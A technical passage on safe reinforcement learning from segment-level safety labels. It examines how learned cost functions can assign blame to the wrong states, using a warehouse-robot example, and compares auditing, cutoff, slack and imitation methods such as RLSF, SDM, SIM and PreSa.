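A learned cost function can be tested by using it to predict the evaluator's labels on new segments, counting a segment as unsafe if any of its states has a cost. This test needs only segment labels, but a cost function can predict almost all of them correctly with its costs on the wrong states. Such errors matter because the solver penalises individual states.

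### Right labels, wrong states

Suppose the warehouse robot now goes on to the edge almost every time it climbs the ramp. Of 100 new segments, 68 visit the aisle and the dock, 2 visit the aisle and the ramp, and 30 visit the aisle, the ramp and the edge. Together they contain 230 state visits.

| States with cost 1 | Segment labels predicted | State visits with the right cost | Edge visits with a cost |
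|---|---|---|---|
| edge only (the truth) | 100 of 100 | 230 of 230 | 30 of 30 |
| ramp only | 98 of 100 | 168 of 230 | 0 of 30 |
| ramp and edge | 98 of 100 | 198 of 230 | 30 of 30 |

The cost function that assigns cost only to the ramp predicts 98 percent of the labels but misses every visit to the dangerous state. An evaluator who accidentally mislabels one segment in fifty would produce as many disagreements.

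*On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) describes how this happens. A classifier that misses a positive item still labels the bag correctly if it marks any other item in the bag as positive, rightly or wrongly. Here the false cost on the ramp hides the missing cost on the edge. Carbonneau and colleagues draw two decision boundaries that both classify every bag correctly, although only one classifies every item correctly. Optimising bag accuracy does not favour that boundary over the other.

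Long segments make the problem worse. Suppose a cost function misses every unsafe state and assigns a cost to 1 percent of the safe ones at random. In an unsafe segment of 500 steps, it assigns a cost to at least one state, and so predicts the right label, about 99.3 percent of the time. On safe segments of the same length, it is right only 0.7 percent of the time. If 99 percent of the segments are unsafe, its overall accuracy is still about 98 percent, so safe and unsafe segments need separate scores.

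According to Carbonneau and colleagues, *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* found only a fairly weak correlation between accuracy on bags and accuracy on items. On some data sets, the best algorithm for bags was average or even the worst for items. The relationship depends on bag size, class balance and the accuracy of the item classifier. Researchers seldom measure the gap, because few benchmarks have true labels for items. *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) also notes that only a few studies compare predicted item labels with the true ones.

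### Comparing states in a simulator

In a simulator with known costs, the recovered costs can be compared directly with the true ones. Overall accuracy is a poor summary because unsafe states are rare. If 1 percent of steps are unsafe, a cost function that never assigns a cost is right on 99 percent of them. Two error rates are more useful: the share of flagged steps (those with cost 1) that are really safe, and the share of unsafe steps that are not flagged. In the original 100 warehouse segments, the copied-label costs flag 80 visits, 50 of them to the harmless ramp, so the first error rate is 62.5 percent. The second is zero.

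Chirra and colleagues plotted inferred costs alongside true ones. In Point Circle, with whole-episode labels, the inferred costs were slightly too high. In Point Goal, where every state had its own label, the inferred costs closely matched the true ones once there was enough data. They conclude that the learned costs correlate strongly with the true ones. Comparing episode totals would not be enough, because a false cost on the ramp can cancel a missing cost on the edge.

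Simulation is often easier for the method than the real task. A scripted evaluator never misses anything through inattention, and a simulated hazard may have no harmless approach like the ramp. The test is a better guide to the real task if the designer adds such an approach, flips some labels and uses the segment length planned for the real evaluator.

### Where TraCeS places its blame

Low and colleagues report the label accuracy of their TraCeS estimator only for reference. They say it is not the main indicator of safety performance, partly because training keeps refining the estimator. They also compared the estimator's predictions with the true total cost on four tasks, though this still checks whole trajectories rather than individual states. The predicted probability of no violation was high for trajectories with a total cost under the limit of 25 and fell quickly above it, with the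 most scatter near the limit.

For single steps, they used two ratios. Let $\tilde c_t$ be the learned cost of step $t$, $c_t$ its true cost, and $t^\star$ the step at which the true total crosses the limit.

$$R_0=\frac{\text{mean of }\tilde c_t\text{ over steps with }c_t=0}{\text{mean of }\tilde c_t\text{ over all steps}}\qquad\qquad R_v=\frac{\text{mean of }\tilde c_t\text{ in a 5-step window near }t^\star}{\text{mean of }\tilde c_t\text{ over all steps}}$$

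A method that spreads blame evenly scores 1 on both $R_0$ and $R_v$, while a good one has $R_0$ well below 1 and $R_v$ well above 1. Low and colleagues conclude from their plots that the learned costs avoid the zero-cost steps and concentrate around the violation. In Ant, BallRun and CarRun, $R_v$ was mostly well above 1 near the crossing.

Both ratios need careful interpretation because beating 1 is easy. Multiplying $R_0$ by the share of zero-cost steps gives the share of all blame that falls on them. In a 1,000-step episode with 25 unsafe steps, an $R_0$ of 0.5 still puts 49 percent of the blame on safe steps. The highest possible $R_v$ is the episode length divided by 5, which is 200 in Ant and 20 in BallRun. An $R_v$ of 10 therefore puts half of the blame inside the window in BallRun but only 5 percent of it in Ant.

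The window is also too wide to distinguish neighbouring steps. If a 100-step trajectory crosses the limit at a single edge step, and the learned cost falls entirely on the ramp step just before it, $R_v$ still has its highest possible value, 20. But $R_0$ is 1.01, slightly worse than even spreading, which reveals the error. The two ratios work best together, and both require the true costs.

### Auditing a sample of states

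Outside a simulator, a person can judge a small random sample of states. Suppose the policy's 1,000-step episodes have an average inferred cost of 50, meaning that 50 steps are flagged as unsafe. The person judges 200 flagged steps and finds that 60 are safe, so an estimated 30 percent of the flags are false. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/200}$, or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 24 to 36 percent. An average episode therefore has about 35 flagged steps that are unsafe and 15 that are safe. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many judgements.

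The sample should consist of visits from the current policy's episodes, since the solver counts visits. Each step should come from a different episode, because neighbouring steps tend to share the same error. The evaluator should see the surrounding trajectory but not the flag, which could influence the answer. Mixing in some unflagged steps helps hide the flag.

Unflagged steps also need their own sample, because the 200 judgements don't measure the dangers that the cost function missed. If 1 percent of the 950 unflagged steps in an average episode are unsafe, the cost function misses 9.5 violations per episode. Suppose the evaluator judges 300 unflagged steps and finds none unsafe. The upper end of a 95 percent interval for the unsafe rate is then roughly $3/300$, or 1 percent. The true cost could therefore be anywhere from 35 to about 44.5, even before allowing for the margin on the first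 sample. With a threshold of 40, the audit can't yet show whether the policy satisfies its constraint. A sample of 600 unflagged steps with none unsafe would lower the top of that range to just under 40.

Random sampling finds few violations when they are rare, so a designer who wants to correct errors should look where they are more likely, such as in unsafe segments with no flagged state. Each of these segments must contain at least one missed violation if its label is right. Carbonneau, Granger and Gagnon (2017), in *Bag-Level Aggregation for Multiple Instance Active Learning in Instance Classification Problems*, study a related strategy, in which an algorithm trained on labels for groups of items ("bags") selects the most informative single items for an expert to label. Labeling steps chosen this way improves the classifier, but the results can't be used to estimate its error rate because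 the steps are not a random sample.

Under the accumulated-cost rule, safety depends on the total cost over a sequence of steps, so the evaluator can't label a single step on its own. The evaluator can judge two prefixes of the trajectory, one that ends just before the step with the largest credit and one that ends with that step. If the estimator has correctly found the step where the total cost crosses the limit, the first prefix is safe and the second is unsafe.

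### Signs of false blame during training

Some errors can be found without new judgements. If the cost function flags a state in a segment labelled safe, either the cost function or the evaluator is wrong. RLSF's buffer stores each state with the label copied from its segment, so these flags are easy to count. In the warehouse, the cost function flags 20 of the 140 visits with safe labels, and all 20 are visits to the ramp. The count misses wrongly flagged states that occur only in unsafe segments.

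Segment labels also set an upper limit on an episode's true cost. If the evaluator marks two 20-step segments of an episode unsafe, the episode has at most 40 unsafe steps. If its inferred cost is 100, at least 60 steps were wrongly flagged as unsafe.

A loss of reward without a gain in safety is another sign that the recovered costs are wrong. In the warehouse, the robot's move from the edge route to the ramp route lowers its reward from 12 to 10 and ends the unsafe labels. Its later retreat to the dock lowers the reward to 4 without improving safety, because the ramp route was already free of unsafe labels.

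The designer can also train several cost functions on the same labels from different random starts. If a state's cost changes from run to run, the labels may not determine it, as can happen when the ramp and the edge always occur together. Carbonneau and colleagues report an earlier comparison in which the algorithms with the best bag accuracy did not give the most consistent item labels. Agreement between runs does not show that the costs are correct, since the copied-label loss gives the ramp the same wrong score of 0.40 on every run.

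### More safe segments through a suspect state

The most direct correction is to send the robot through the suspect state and label the result. Fifteen more safe aisle-and-ramp segments would raise the ramp's share of safe visits from 20/50 (0.40) to 35/65 (0.54), and its cost would become 0. In general, a state with $n_g$ safe visits and $n_b$ unsafe ones needs at least $n_b-n_g$ more safe visits for its cost to become 0.

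This number can be large. A state with 100 safe visits and 900 unsafe ones needs 800 more safe visits. The current policy avoids the state, so the designer has to steer the robot there, and if the state really is unsafe, the robot drives into danger. For some states, such as backing away from the edge, the robot can never collect these safe visits, so the evaluator has to judge shorter pieces of the segment instead.

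### A lower cutoff

Lowering the cutoff requires no extra labels. With correct labels and feedback on every state, unsafe states score 0 under the copied-label loss, and every safe state with at least one safe label scores above 0. Any cutoff between 0 and 0.40 would therefore separate the edge from the ramp.

Doran and Ray prove a general version of this. If every safe state has a safe share of at least $\gamma$, and the learned scores are within $\gamma/2$ of the true shares, every unsafe state scores below $\gamma/2$ and every safe state scores above it. The ranking is then perfect as measured by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe state looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. In their experiments, ordinary classifiers trained on copied labels often ranked items very well despite poor accuracy. Turning the ranking into costs requires a cutoff based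 on $\gamma$, which nobody knows in advance. In the warehouse $\gamma$ is 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.2 would work.

Giving safe labels a higher weight also corrects the ramp. If each state's cost is stored separately, a weight of $w$ has the same effect as a cutoff of $1/(1+w)$. The table shows what happens as the cutoff falls. The third column assumes that every other step is unsafe with probability 1 percent, and the fourth shows how often the evaluator can miss an unsafe state before that state loses its cost.

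| Cutoff | Equivalent weight on safe labels | Longest segment at which a safe state avoids a cost | Share of violations the evaluator can miss | Cost of the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 69 steps | 50% | 1 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 110 steps | 33% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 161 steps | 20% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 299 steps | 5% | 0 |

A lower cutoff permits longer segments but increases the harm from the evaluator's mistakes and from a neural network that confuses an unsafe state with its safe neighbours. At a cutoff of 0.05, the edge loses its cost if 5 percent of the visits to similar states carry safe labels. Low cutoffs also need more data, because a safe state with a long-run safe share of 10 percent has a 12 percent chance of getting no safe label in 20 visits, and it then looks like an unsafe one.

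The audit can help choose the cutoff because the evaluator has judged both flagged and unflagged steps. The designer can pick the value that best separates safe from unsafe steps in one half of the sample, then measure its error rates on the other half.

### A slack on the cost threshold

Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the threshold $c_{\max}$ instead of correcting the inferred costs. If $b$ is the overestimation bias, a policy whose inferred cost is at most $c_{\max}+b$ has a true cost of at most $c_{\max}$. Because $b$ is unknown in advance, they add a constant $\delta$ to the threshold. They tested several values of $\delta$ in Car Circle, where the bias was high, and larger values improved performance more. But the safety guarantee holds only if $\delta\le b$, and $\delta$ must be tuned.

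The bias also differs between policies, so a slack that suits one may be too large for another. In the warehouse, the dock, ramp and edge routes have inferred costs of 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 4, 10 and 12. With a threshold of 0 and $\delta=1$, the best policy correctly takes the ramp route, which earns 10 at no true cost. If the ramp route earned only 7, the solver would instead choose a policy that alternates between the dock and the edge. That policy earns 8 and satisfies the relaxed constraint because its average inferred cost is 1, but it drives along the edge in half of its episodes. Its bias is only 0.5, so a slack of 1 is too large for it.

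An audit gives a starting value for $\delta$. In the example above, false flags add about 15 to the inferred cost, and the lower end of the interval is about 12. Missed violations reduce the safe slack further. The estimate applies only to the audited policy, so the designer has to repeat the audit as the policy changes. A solver with a looser budget will also search for policies that exploit the extra slack.

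### Treating unsafe segments as unlabelled

Only the labels copied from unsafe segments can be wrong, so *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) treats items in negative bags as labelled and the rest as unlabelled, much as in semi-supervised learning. The paper argues that training on bag results alone ignores important information about items and may leave a model unable to recognise the harder positive ones. It uses self-training, in which a model's own predictions serve as labels for the unlabelled items. This removes the 30 wrong labels on the ramp, but an early wrong prediction can become training data for the next round.

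Another family of methods learns from one known class and an unlabelled mixture. These methods first estimate what share of the mixture belongs to the unknown class. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* mentions multiple-instance methods that begin similarly, by estimating the share of positive items in the bags. An evaluator could measure the share of unsafe states by judging random states from unsafe segments. In the warehouse it is one third, because 30 of the 90 visits in unsafe segments are to the edge.

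Another common assumption is that safe visits in unsafe segments are spread across states in the same proportions as visits in safe segments. This fails for states on the way to danger, such as the ramp, because they are visited more often in unsafe segments. Safe segments contain 70 aisle visits, 50 dock visits and 20 ramp visits. In those proportions, the 60 safe visits in unsafe segments would include 30 to the aisle, about 21 to the dock and about 9 to the ramp. Unsafe segments actually contain 30 ramp visits, about 21 more than expected, so a method that relies on this assumption treats most of them as unsafe.

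Doran and Ray's strategy of accepting every safe label avoids this assumption and gives the correct answer on the full warehouse data. But a single wrong safe label on the edge forces it to mark the edge as safe. In terms of the table above, it gives safe labels infinite weight.

### Learning a policy without explicit costs

Every correction so far is meant to repair the cost of each state. The two imitation baselines in the RLSF experiments, Safe Distribution Matching (SDM) and self-imitation learning (SIM), instead train the policy directly from the labels. Each cell below gives the average return, then the share of steps with a violation (lower is better).

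| Task | RLSF | SDM | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4; 1.9% | 36.2; 11.4% | 22.3; 35.2% |
| Car Circle | 9.4; 0.5% | 5.2; 6.2% | 6.3; 4.5% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 16.1; 0.01% | 87.0; 92.8% | 2.2; 13.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,113; 0.06% | 3,032; 59.4% | 257; 0% |

SDM sometimes earned more than RLSF by breaking the constraint most of the time. On HalfCheetah, SIM never broke the constraint but earned almost nothing. When SIM had the true costs, its best run on HalfCheetah returned 2,498 with violations in 0.06 percent of steps, so imitation can work on this task, although a best run looks better than the average.

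Imitation also doesn't escape the problem of blame. Both baselines maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the states in the policy's and the good trajectories, with distribution $\rho$, and those in the bad ones, with distribution $\rho^B$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^B)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho^B(s,a)}$$

The logarithm acts as a score for each state. If the warehouse robot behaves as in its 70 safe segments, the ramp makes up 14 percent of the robot's visits, compared with 33 percent of visits in unsafe segments. This gives the ramp a score of −0.85, while the aisle's score is 0.41. The objective therefore pushes the robot away from the harmless ramp, as the copied-label costs do.

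A more recent method, PreSa, works offline from recorded segments and needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. Its data are pairs of segments in which a person prefers one for its reward, with a safety label on each segment. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) present it in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. They argue that errors compound when a method first learns reward and cost models and then runs constrained reinforcement learning on them.

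The preference part raises the policy's probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to the others. The safety part gives each segment $\sigma$ a score $u(\sigma)$, based on how likely the policy is to produce its actions compared with a reference policy. With $y=1$ for safe and $y=-1$ for unsafe, the loss is

$$1-\text{sigmoid}\big(y\,u(\sigma)\big)$$

so safe segments should score high and unsafe ones low. PreSa minimises the preference loss subject to a constraint that the policy's scores classify the labelled segments correctly with an average probability of at least $\delta$ (here a required accuracy, unrelated to the slack). A Lagrange multiplier balances the two parts, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

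Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on simulated control tasks with synthetic labels and on driving tasks with real human feedback. They report that it consistently met the safety constraints and earned more reward than other methods with the same kind of feedback. It was at least as safe as offline methods that had the true rewards and costs. In the driving tasks, it completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than both methods that used only preferences and an adapted version of Safe RLHF, which learns separate reward and cost models.

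The safety loss still has to divide blame within a segment. If the score is the sum of the actions' log-probabilities, an unsafe label on an aisle-ramp-edge segment pushes all three down equally. The push is strongest at a score of 0, where the loss has a slope of 0.25, and falls to 0.007 at a score of −5. Once the policy has made the edge unlikely enough, the loss barely pushes down the ramp, as under the exact likelihood. The slope is equally small at a score of +5, so the loss also does little to correct an unsafe segment that the policy strongly favours.

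PreSa does not produce a cost function, so no one can audit the flags, move the cutoff or reuse the function to train a different robot, as Chirra and colleagues did with Doggo. PreSa's constraint applies to how well the policy sorts recorded segments, so it does not directly limit violations in new episodes. The remaining check is to watch the finished policy run. If an evaluator labels 100 new episodes and finds none unsafe, the rate of unsafe episodes could still be as high as 3 percent.
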